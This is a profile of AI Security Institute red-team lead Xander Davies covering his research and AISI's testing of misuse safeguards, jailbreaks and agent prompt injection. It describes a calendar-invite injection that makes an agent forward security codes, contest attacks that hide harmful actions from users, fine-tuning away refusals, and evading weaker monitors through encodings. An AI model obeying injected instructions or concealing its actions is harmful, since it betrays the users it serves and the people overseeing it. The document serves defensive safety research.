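# Xander Davies on misuse safeguards and jailbreak robustness at the UK AI Security Institute

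## Davies's early research and his move to the AI Security Institute

Xander Davies is an American computer scientist who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that studies the most serious risks from advanced AI. A red team attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Davies's team attacks the protections that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic put on their models, then gives the companies its results. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," he told The New York Times for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI has roughly 100 employees and no regulatory power, so it cannot require companies to fix the weaknesses it finds.

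The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, lists three sub-teams within the red team. The alignment sub-team looks for models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, the control sub-team tests measures meant to stop AI systems from causing harm, and the misuse sub-team tests whether people can use a model for dangerous purposes. Most of Davies's publications since joining the institute concern human attackers.

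### Misuse safeguards and the ways around them

In the conference talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies (2025) defined safeguards as technical controls that model providers use to reduce the risk from attacks specific to AI. A misuse safeguard, more narrowly, is a technical measure that a developer uses to keep people from getting harmful information or actions out of an AI system. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, and can also add a classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or answers and flags or blocks the harmful ones.

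A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Sometimes rewording the request is enough. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests to the same system, so it is far more useful to an attacker, who doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each request.

A developer's options for dealing with this depend on who holds the model. Users reach a hosted model (also called a closed model) only through the developer's servers, where the developer can run classifiers and watch for abuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model's learned parameters, run them and alter them. The usual way to alter them is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and a user can fine-tune a model until it stops refusing. Some developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models, which gives attackers another way to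 get around safeguards.

Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, because the user is innocent. An attacker places hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In Davies's example, a user asks an agent to check the day's appointments, but a stranger has sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its text. The agent reads the invitation and follows the stranger's instructions instead of finishing the user's task. In the version Davies showed, the agent searched the user's account for security codes and forwarded them.

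### From Harvard to AISI

Davies studied computer science at Harvard, in the class of 2023. He founded the Harvard AI Safety Team in the spring of 2022, after he had begun machine learning research and encountered the argument that "increasingly powerful AI systems might pose serious risks to humanity," as he told The Harvard Crimson. His post *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, from that summer, describes a club of about fifteen active members that aimed to draw Harvard undergraduates into technical AI safety careers. Members met over dinner on Monday evenings, spent about half of each meeting reading papers in silence, and then discussed them. They had no homework. Davies acknowledged the risk that some of the students the club introduced to AI might go on to help build harmful systems.

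The club grew quickly. By December 2022, according to the organisers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, it and a sister group at MIT had drawn more than 230 applicants to an introductory course and enrolled about 130 of them in 13 weekly reading groups. About 60 were still attending. The groups also ran retreats and courses on AI governance, and paired 20 students with research mentors. The organisers said their mistakes included poor retention at MIT and focusing on beginners at the expense of experienced members. The Harvard group later took the name AI Safety Student Team (AISST). Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) gave its membership as about 60 undergraduate and graduate students, and a later AISST membership page gives about 95 across the college and the graduate schools.

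Davies then joined the founding team of AISI, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. There he founded and led the group that attacks safeguards, originally called Safeguards Analysis. In 2024 he also began a doctorate at Oxford under Yarin Gal and Sadie Creese, according to OATML, Gal's research group. MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team*, a page for trainee researchers who want to work with the team, lists him in both roles.

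### Grokking and double descent

Before joining AISI, Davies studied how neural networks learn. His main paper from that period is about two oddities in how they generalise to examples they did not see in training.

Researchers normally split their data into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which they hold back. In grokking, the network soon scores almost perfectly on the training set but does no better than chance on the test set. Test performance climbs only after much more training, eventually becoming perfect. Alethea Power and colleagues described the effect in 2022 in small networks learning arithmetic. In double descent, test performance improves, gets worse as the network overfits (fits the training examples in ways that do not carry over to new data), and then improves again. The name refers to the test error, which falls twice. Double descent can appear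 as researchers make the network larger (model-wise) or train it for longer (epoch-wise, where an epoch is one pass through the training data).

Davies, Lauro Langosco and David Krueger proposed in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) that grokking and double descent are instances of the same phenomenon. Power and colleagues had treated them as distinct because grokking occurs so long after the network has fitted its training set. Davies and Langosco share first authorship, and Krueger is the last author.

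Their hypothesis treats a network as a set of "patterns", distinct mechanisms for classifying inputs. The network might memorise some examples and apply a rule of thumb to others. Patterns differ in how fast the network learns them and how well they generalise. On this account, grokking and double descent both occur when the network first learns fast patterns that generalise badly, and training eventually favours a slower pattern that generalises well.

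The authors wrote this down as a small mathematical model. The probability that pattern $i$ classifies a training example correctly at time $t$ follows an S-shaped curve,

$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i (t - b_i)}},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the ceiling the pattern can reach, $\alpha_i$ its learning speed and $b_i$ the moment of steepest growth. The network gets a training example right if any pattern does, so training accuracy is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i(t))$. For test accuracy, each pattern also has a score $g_i$ between 0 and 1 for how well it generalises. Where several patterns succeed on an example, the formula averages their scores. The exception is a "preferred" pattern, which stands for the network's built-in leanings: wherever it succeeds, its score alone counts.

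Three patterns are enough to produce both double descent and grokking. The heuristic pattern is fast and generalises well, the overfitting pattern is a little slower and generalises badly, and the slow-generalising pattern comes last, generalises well and is the preferred one. In an invented example, the heuristic and slow patterns generalise perfectly, the overfitting pattern does not generalise at all, and the heuristic covers at most 60% of examples. Once the network has learned the heuristic, test accuracy is 60%. The overfitting pattern then spreads to every training example, which brings training accuracy to 100%. But the average score on the heuristic's examples is now one half, so test accuracy drops to 30%. When the slow pattern has spread to 80% of examples and overridden the others there, test accuracy recovers to 86%, completing the double descent curve. Changing only the two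 ceilings, to 2% for the heuristic and 100% for the slow pattern, produces grokking instead. Test accuracy reaches 2%, falls to 1%, stays there until the slow pattern develops, and then rises to 100%.

A model with this many adjustable numbers can fit many different curves, so the match alone is weak evidence. Davies and colleagues found more evidence by training small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic on the whole numbers from 0 to 96. If grokking is double descent with a weak heuristic, test accuracy should show a small early bump, and it did. The network soon learns that zero divided by anything is zero and gets all such test examples right. Accuracy on the other examples then falls below chance. Davies and colleagues think this is probably because the answers a network memorises for a given number are wrong for unseen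 problems involving that number. The bump was already visible in the results of Power and colleagues, who had not remarked on it.

Davies and his co-authors also claimed that patterns develop with model size much as they do with training time. If so, grokking should appear as the network gets larger, even when the length of training is fixed. They varied the width of their transformers and trained them for up to 400,000 steps. As width increased, the loss on the test set (a measure of error) first fell, then rose steeply around the size at which the network could fit its training set, then fell again. This was the first demonstration of model-wise grokking. It is stronger evidence than the fitted curves because it tested a prediction that could have failed, though it comes from a single arithmetic task.

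Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, does not fit easily into the unified picture. It can keep a network from learning slow features in the double-descent setting, but in grokking it makes generalisation happen sooner. Davies and colleagues speculated that it does this by hampering memorisation, but did not take the explanation further.

Their interest in generalisation came from AI safety. A good theory of it might let developers predict when a network will acquire a capability, or whether a system that seeks its operator's approval will start to deceive the operator to get more approval. They conceded that the same theory could speed up the development of dangerous capabilities, and called their argument for going ahead speculative.

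Later researchers have taken up the idea of competing speeds more readily than the claim that the two phenomena are one. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) credits the paper with the first demonstration of model-wise grokking, but counts its hypothesis among several thoughtful explanations without rigorous proof. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured the competition. They timed how long transformers of many sizes took to learn modular division, and how long networks of the same sizes took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Small networks generalised at once, even when they had ample room to memorise, because they memorised more slowly than they generalised. Grokking began near the size at which memorising became faster. Across ten datasets, this crossing point ranked the onset of grokking almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.988), but it overestimated the size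 by about 48%. The fitted curves also implied that no network of any size would grok consistently beyond a modulus of about 168. This held at 193, 197 and 199 but failed in five cases in between. The method needs recalibrating for each training set-up, and the results for networks of different depth were inconclusive.

Other papers have offered competing explanations of grokking and double descent or cast doubt on a unified one. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) also links the first two, through competition between memorising and generalising circuits, and ties double descent to a shortage of training data: with enough data, test performance rises steadily with model size. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) keep the idea of unequal learning speeds but apply it to different parts of the network, the layers that build a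 representation of the input and the final layer that reads an answer off it. In their grokking experiments, the representation improved slowly from early on while the final layer quickly fit the training set. Their double-descent example is harder to reconcile with Davies's account. It depended on deliberately wrong labels in the training data and disappeared when they removed those labels. The representation itself also got worse while test performance dipped. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) likewise argues that explaining double descent with noisy data requires a new mechanism beyond differences in learning speed.

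The most direct disagreement comes from *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), which puts grokking and double descent in different universality classes, a physics term for families of transitions that behave alike near the tipping point. The comparison uses double descent in a linear model, so it does not settle the question for deep networks. The question may also matter little in practice, since *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed.

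### Two other papers from 2023

By 2023, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the main way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People rate the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the assistant (the policy) to score well with the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) sorts the method's failings by these steps. Stephen Casper, a member of the Harvard group, and Davies were equal first authors among 32. Some problems come from the feedback itself. For example, raters who saw only flat images of a robot hand rewarded it for moving into their line of sight to an object instead of towards the object. Other problems arise when the reward model generalises incorrectly from the ratings, or when the policy learns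 unwanted behaviour while being trained to maximise reward. The survey also separates tractable problems, which better practice within RLHF could address, from fundamental ones, which would require a different method. It classes careless rating as tractable and people's inability to judge difficult work as fundamental. In one study it cites, raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Casper, Davies and colleagues admit that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp. They also note that RLHF had not made models robust to jailbreaks.

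In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023), Davies and his colleagues looked for the parts of a language model that fetch a variable's value when it works out a sum such as x + y. Davies, Max Nadeau and Nikhil Prakash were equal first authors. They studied Meta's LLaMA-13B and began by listing the effects ("desiderata") that the right parts should have. Replacing the activity of those parts with activity recorded while the model read a different value of x should change the answer to match. Using a recording from a problem with a different operation, such as subtraction instead of addition, should leave the answer unchanged. An automated search through 1,640 components found nine attention heads (units that move information between words) and one processing layer that fitted. Swapping their activity changed the answer as intended in 84% of the value tests and left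 it unchanged in 82% of the operation tests. The results also held for multiplication, which was not used in the search. The workshop study was small and scored only the first digit of each answer.

### AISI's safeguards problems in 2025

In his February 2025 talk, Davies described the previous year's work as low-stakes and lopsided, with attackers extracting harmful information from models far more easily than developers could prevent it. He expected more capable models, stronger defences and more sophisticated attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from the same year, sets out his team's plans for safeguards. The talk and the agenda both identify the same three problems.

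Defending hosted models comes first in the talk. Davies argued that this is worthwhile even if a determined person can download a capable open-weight model, because the aim is to keep defenders ahead of attackers and give society time to prepare. The argument works only as long as the best hosted models are more capable than the downloadable ones. He doubted that anyone could prevent jailbreaks forever, and thought it more realistic to make them short-lived by spotting a working jailbreak and quickly training the model against it. He also wanted defenders to get new capabilities early, and safeguards to be cheap enough for companies to adopt. The agenda adds research on monitoring that looks for misuse after the fact, and on combinations of safeguards.

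Third-party attacks turn a harmless user's AI system against that user or others. Besides prompt injection, the agenda lists data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from, and model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the weights directly. Davies regarded this field as much younger and thought it first needed good benchmarks. Meanwhile, he advised developers to keep track of what their agents can do, since an agent vulnerable to hijacking is more dangerous the more it can do.

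According to the AI Security Institute, many safeguards become largely infeasible once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can fine-tune refusals away or design attacks while seeing exactly how the model works. The agenda proposes to study unlearning, which tries to remove a harmful capability from a trained model, and the filtering of training data so that the model never acquires it. It leaves open whether any feasible solution exists, and Davies told his audience that preventing misuse of open-weight models was "seeming much more difficult" than the other goals.

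## Measuring how hard a model's safeguards are to break

Davies's team usually measures a safeguard by how long an expert red-teamer needs to find a universal jailbreak. Davies doubts that anyone can prevent jailbreaks forever, so developers learn more from this time than from the fact that his team has broken another model. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, a jailbreak counts as strong only if the answers it extracts are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Accuracy matters because some jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more compliant, so the attacker gets poor answers.

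In *State of Jailbreaks*, a short conference talk, Davies (2025) called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. One limitation is that AISI times only specialists. It expects a novice to need far longer, but doesn't estimate how much longer. Luck also affects the times, since a red-teamer may hit on the right idea in the first hour or the tenth, and AISI gives its headline results as single times with no range.

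Time measures how hard a jailbreak is to find, which can be very different from how hard it is to use. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the developer fixes the weakness. A forbidden answer also may not help anyone do harm, because it may be too technical for the person who asked or cover only a small part of what an attack requires. Researchers have to study people using an AI system to measure uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that the system gives them.

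### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but finding them was taking much longer for the best-defended systems. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and over 7 hours to break the second, roughly 40 times as long. Davies told his audience that he would have been very happy to hear that figure six months earlier.

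The ratio partly compares two different activities, because the red-teamer applied an already public attack to the first model but needed a new one for the second. If the new attack leaked before the developer fixed the weakness, breaking the second model might take minutes too. AISI also scored this comparison by how often the models complied with harmful requests. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI warns that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice. However, the ratio may understate the improvement, since the team had six more months of practice by the second test. Davies said that whenever defenders make progress, attackers develop more sophisticated methods.

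The time needed to break a model's safeguards varies just as much among models of the same age. Among the latest models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around 5 hours. Open-weight models were quick to break, since users can remove their safeguards. Times also vary by type of request. Davies described one model that took about 5 hours to break on biological requests and about 10 minutes on other harmful ones. Even within one category of misuse, safeguards can miss some requests, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. This variation helps explain why a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while people on social media post harmful answers from the same model.

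### Investment and capability

Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. He said that when he entered the field, some people expected smarter models to understand their situation well enough to resist manipulation. He has not seen evidence that this is the main cause of the improvement.

His chart on this point compares models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. A straight line relating the two scores accounts for 9.7% of the variation in robustness between models ($R^2 = 0.097$, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies acknowledged that more capable models tended to be a little more robust, but a model's GPQA score barely helps predict how well it resists attack. With only around twenty models, a correlation this weak could also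 arise by chance.

The chart doesn't measure investment, so it can't show that investment explains the other 90% of the variation. That variation could also come from training methods, the choice of attacks, or the weaknesses of GPQA, which Davies himself called flawed. In the talk, he set the chart beside the 40-fold increase, but the two are hard to compare because the chart covers attacks on agents across many kinds of harm, while the 40-fold figure covers the time experts needed to extract biological information.

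The model that took 5 hours to break on biology and 10 minutes on everything else is better evidence. Its general capability was the same in both tests, so capability cannot explain the gap, but extra classifiers and training aimed at biological misuse can. Investment may not be the whole explanation, because AISI points out that a category with few harmless uses may be easier to block without inconveniencing honest users. AISI also says that greater capability can weaken safeguards, since an attacker and a strong model may communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The evidence that capability alone does not make a model robust is stronger than the evidence that investment accounts for most of the difference.

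### Testing with Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described how government testers had attacked their safeguards and what the companies had fixed as a result. The testers came from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

AISI began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the monitoring models, which helped them find weaknesses faster. OpenAI switched off individual protections so that AISI could test the others separately. The teams met about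 once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI made changes and AISI attacked again.

AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made changes to the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers. One group of faults had let harmful material enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. By the end of the most intensive period, AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. Measuring only the expert time needed to find a jailbreak leaves out the protection these flags provide. OpenAI had suspended its account bans for the tests, but an ordinary attacker who set off that many flags would probably be banned before finishing.

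Anthropic gave UK AISI and US CAISI early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers also had access to models with protections ranging from none to full, details of the safeguards' design, and real-time classifier scores. The post credits the findings to the two institutes jointly. They found a weakness that bypassed the early classifiers completely, which Anthropic patched. They also found a more sophisticated universal jailbreak, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because fixing that attack alone would have left similar ones open. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result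 to improve its defences when it published the post.

Both accounts come from companies describing their own products, and neither gives attack times from before and after the fixes. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the testers had non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and says the work depended on that access. The companies grant it voluntarily. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing in 2026, and only selected US organisations could use the model. AISI can still look for weaknesses after a launch, but by then it is too late for Anthropic to fix them before people start using the model.

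### Agents that act on harmful requests

An agent can describe a harmful task and also carry it out, and a model that refuses in conversation may not refuse when it has tools. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), on which Davies was the senior author, tests this with 110 basic tasks in 11 categories of harm, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Rewordings bring the total to 440. Each task requires an agent to use two to eight simulated tools, such as a search engine or an email account, often in a particular order.

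The researchers record refusals separately from ability. A human-written checklist gives partial credit for each step the agent completes, and a second language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is convincing. The researchers also wrote a harmless counterpart to each task, so they could compare a jailbroken agent with the same agent doing legitimate work.

The 2024 results varied widely. The researchers made each request directly, then repeated it with a jailbreak that they had adapted from one for chatbots:

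| Model | Harm score, direct request | Harm score, with jailbreak | Refusals, direct request | Refusals, with jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Mistral's model rarely refused harmful requests even without a jailbreak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually refused direct requests, but the jailbreak stopped most of these refusals with almost no loss of skill. It scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, compared with 82% on the harmless versions. GPT-4o lost slightly more, scoring 84.2% compared with 89.9%. These models are now old, and the tasks were fairly easy even for them. The simulated tools make the test safe to run but less realistic, so a high score shows that an agent will attempt harmful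 work and has the basic skills, not that it could commit a serious crime.

### Two public contests

AgentHarm tests agents whose own users want to do harm. Gray Swan's contest, which supplied the data for Davies's chart, also covered prompt injection, where the user is innocent. AISI sponsored it with several AI companies and helped coordinate the judging. For a month in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 agents in 44 simulated workplaces and services. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts, of which over 60,000 made an agent break its rules. Every model failed at least once on every type of forbidden behaviour.

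Attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when the instructions were hidden in material that the agent would read, compared with 5.7% when they were typed to the agent directly. The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With ten tries per forbidden behaviour, most models failed on nearly all of the behaviours.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest devoted to prompt injection. Davies is one of its many authors. In the contest, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply, so the user would not notice. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

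About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest, but the rules differed too much for the similarity to mean much. Requiring concealment made the later contest harder, but the contest also showed attackers the whole preceding conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers would seldom know. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, whereas they beat every model in the earlier contest in every scenario. That result is more promising, but Opus 4.5 faced only about 12,000 attempts, while the earlier models averaged over 80,000 each. Successes against each model kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate, so more attempts would probably have produced more failures.

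Dziemian and colleagues also compared robustness with GPQA scores and again found only a weak relationship. More capable models had somewhat lower attack success rates ($r = -0.31$), but with 13 models the result was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, robustness rose with capability, as the attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. The researchers concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. This fits Davies's view, but it does not isolate investment as the cause of the differences. Gray Swan has since run new rounds of the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

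### The picture in 2026

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that Davies's team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The 2025 result took a similar seven hours, but that test concerned biology and the attackers had gained experience since, so safeguards may still have improved. In September Davies wrote in a post that his team had found critical jailbreaks at nearly all the major AI companies.

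In July, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published results that seem at first to conflict with this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took less than $300 to break.

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced red-teamer. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological or cyber threats. Of the random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers estimated that an attacker searching at random would spend about $58 to find a universal attack against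 Grok and $278 to find one against Gemini. Of the 500 guided attacks, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

All four were their companies' flagship models, so capability alone is unlikely to explain a more than hundredfold gap in cost. The strength of Grok's safeguards also varies by type of request, the same pattern AISI had found. The guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was at least as easy to break in the other four areas.

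The two models that withstood the attacks were tested only against fixed ones, which FAR.AI's researchers had prepared in advance. They left out methods that adapt to the target's responses, which they consider particularly effective against the most robust models but too expensive to run on this scale. AISI's experts do adapt their attacks, sometimes for hours and sometimes with inside knowledge of the safeguards, so a model can withstand all 1,500 prepared attacks and still fail against a specialist. AISI had also shown in February 2026 that an automated attack could get past the strongest classifiers in deployment. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either of the two stronger models would cost more than $14,000, if one exists, but that figure applies only to random search with its own set of techniques, and a better method could cost less.

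## Turning test results into a decision about release

Suppose an expert needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for a new model, as AISI's expert did in 2025. The developer can't decide whether to release the model from that number alone. The decision also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, what they could do with its answers, whether the jailbreak still works a week later, and how much risk the developer will accept. Davies's team has worked on this problem in two stages. In February 2025 AISI published a procedure for collecting the evidence, and in May Davies and colleagues inside and outside the institute published a method for estimating harm from it.

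### AISI's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes the procedure. The institute's safeguards team wrote it, and no individual authors are listed. An accompanying template for developers turns the recommendations into a list of questions.

A developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a post introducing the procedure, gives the example of a usage policy that forbids malicious cyber attacks. The developer turns this rule for users into a requirement that its safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. AISI also recommends naming the attackers the requirement covers, since safeguards that stop a lone amateur may not stop a state's hackers.

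Next, the developer lists its safeguards. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep attackers from using the model, and maintenance safeguards keep the other protections working over time. For the cyber requirement, a developer might combine a classifier that blocks requests for malware, identity checks with account bans, and regular retraining of the classifier on newly discovered jailbreaks.

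The developer then documents evidence that these safeguards work. In the cyber example, it could hire a red team, run a fixed set of hacking requests through the system, and use another AI system to search for jailbreaks. The seven-hour result would be one piece of this evidence. AISI wants outsiders to collect some of the evidence or check what the developer has collected.

The fourth step is a plan for retesting the safeguards at regular intervals, because a new jailbreak can defeat safeguards that did well in earlier tests. Finally, the developer argues in writing that its safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI suggests sending this argument to third parties for criticism and publishing a version without sensitive details.

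The cyber requirement is hard to apply at this last step. Since AISI had broken every system it tested, no developer could honestly argue that its safeguards prevent all misuse. It has to argue that the remaining risk is small enough, which requires a measure of risk and a limit on how much is acceptable. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes choosing these as the key remaining challenge.

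### From hours of red-teaming to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) offers one way to set such a limit and check a model against it. Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and AISI's Robert Kirk contributed equally, and Davies is the last of the six authors. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to other dangerous industries.

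In the example, a hypothetical developer hosts an assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer wants to show that the protected assistant adds no more than a certain amount of expected harm, $T$, measured for instance in deaths or financial damage per year. The argument covers novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A novice who works towards large-scale harm for more than two weeks counts as making a misuse attempt.

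To measure the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone trying to misuse the model would need to ask. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see these requests. Red-teamers try to get answers to them in any order, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

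Constant bans would interrupt the red-teamers' work, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds a time penalty. A separate red team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer combines the adjusted curves into $E(r)$, the total time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get $r$ requests answered.

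This goes into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year ($a$), the damage from each success ($D$), how long attackers are willing to work (a distribution $f_T$), and the chance of success after $t$ days of work ($p(t)$). Expected annual harm is then

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the unprotected assistant's success curve, apparently a misprint.)

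The red-team results come in through the success curve for the protected assistant:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the number of requests a novice makes per day, and "pre" and "post" mean before and after the developer adds safeguards. A novice who would need $r/Q$ days to reach some chance of success with the unprotected assistant needs $E(r)$ more days with the protected one. In this model, safeguards reduce harm only by using up attackers' time.

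### What seven hours buys

As an illustration, suppose that 100 novices a year each work for 180 days, that each success causes $1 billion in damage, and that the developer will accept at most $500 million a year in added expected harm. Each novice has a 0.12% chance of success without the assistant and a 1.2% chance with an assistant that has no safeguards. With the assistant, the chance rises in proportion to the number of days not spent evading safeguards.

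| Situation | Productive days | Chance of success | Expected harm per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistant | – | 0.12% | $120m | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 180 | 1.20% | $1,200m | $1,080m |
| One seven-hour jailbreak that keeps working | 179 | 1.19% | $1,193m | $1,073m |
| Four days of evasion for every productive day | 36 | 0.24% | $240m | $120m |

Seven hours is about one working day, so if the jailbreak keeps working, the attacker has lost one day out of 180 and the safeguards have achieved almost nothing. Even if finding it took a novice a month, the added risk would still be $880 million. The safeguards bring the risk under the limit only when the developer fixes jailbreaks quickly and bans accounts, so that attackers have to keep finding new jailbreaks and opening new accounts. On these numbers, a developer could reasonably release a model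 that takes seven hours to break if each jailbreak soon stopped working, and should hold it back otherwise. This supports Davies's case for making jailbreaks short-lived.

Suppose the safeguards in the last row are in place and someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Evading the safeguards then takes no effort, but the risk rises gradually because people already partway through an attempt can't recover the time they've lost. In this example, the added risk starts at $120 million a year and climbs by about $5.3 million a day. It reaches $280 million after 30 days, passes the $500 million limit after 71 days, and levels off at $1,080 million after 180 days. A developer that fixes the weakness within a month stays under the limit. If attempts took 60 days instead of 180, with the same chances of success at the end, the risk would pass the limit on day 24 and a one-month response would be too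 slow.

Clymer and colleagues simulated the same situation with their own example settings. The risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so they judged a one-month response fast enough, though they call the one-month figure arbitrary. Their hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below $T$. It keeps a red team searching, including on social media and black markets, while the assistant is available. If the estimate is heading past $T$, the developer repairs the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

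The written safety case combines these pieces into one argument. The developer has to show that novices following the pathway it studied are the only serious source of added risk, that its tests and estimates err on the side of caution, that it will respond within the month, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

### Weak points in the argument

The red team's results are the only input to the model that the developer measures at all directly. The others depend heavily on expert judgement, and errors multiply. In the example above, if 1,000 people a year made attempts instead of 100, the assistant would add $1.2 billion of expected harm even with its safeguards working exactly as planned.

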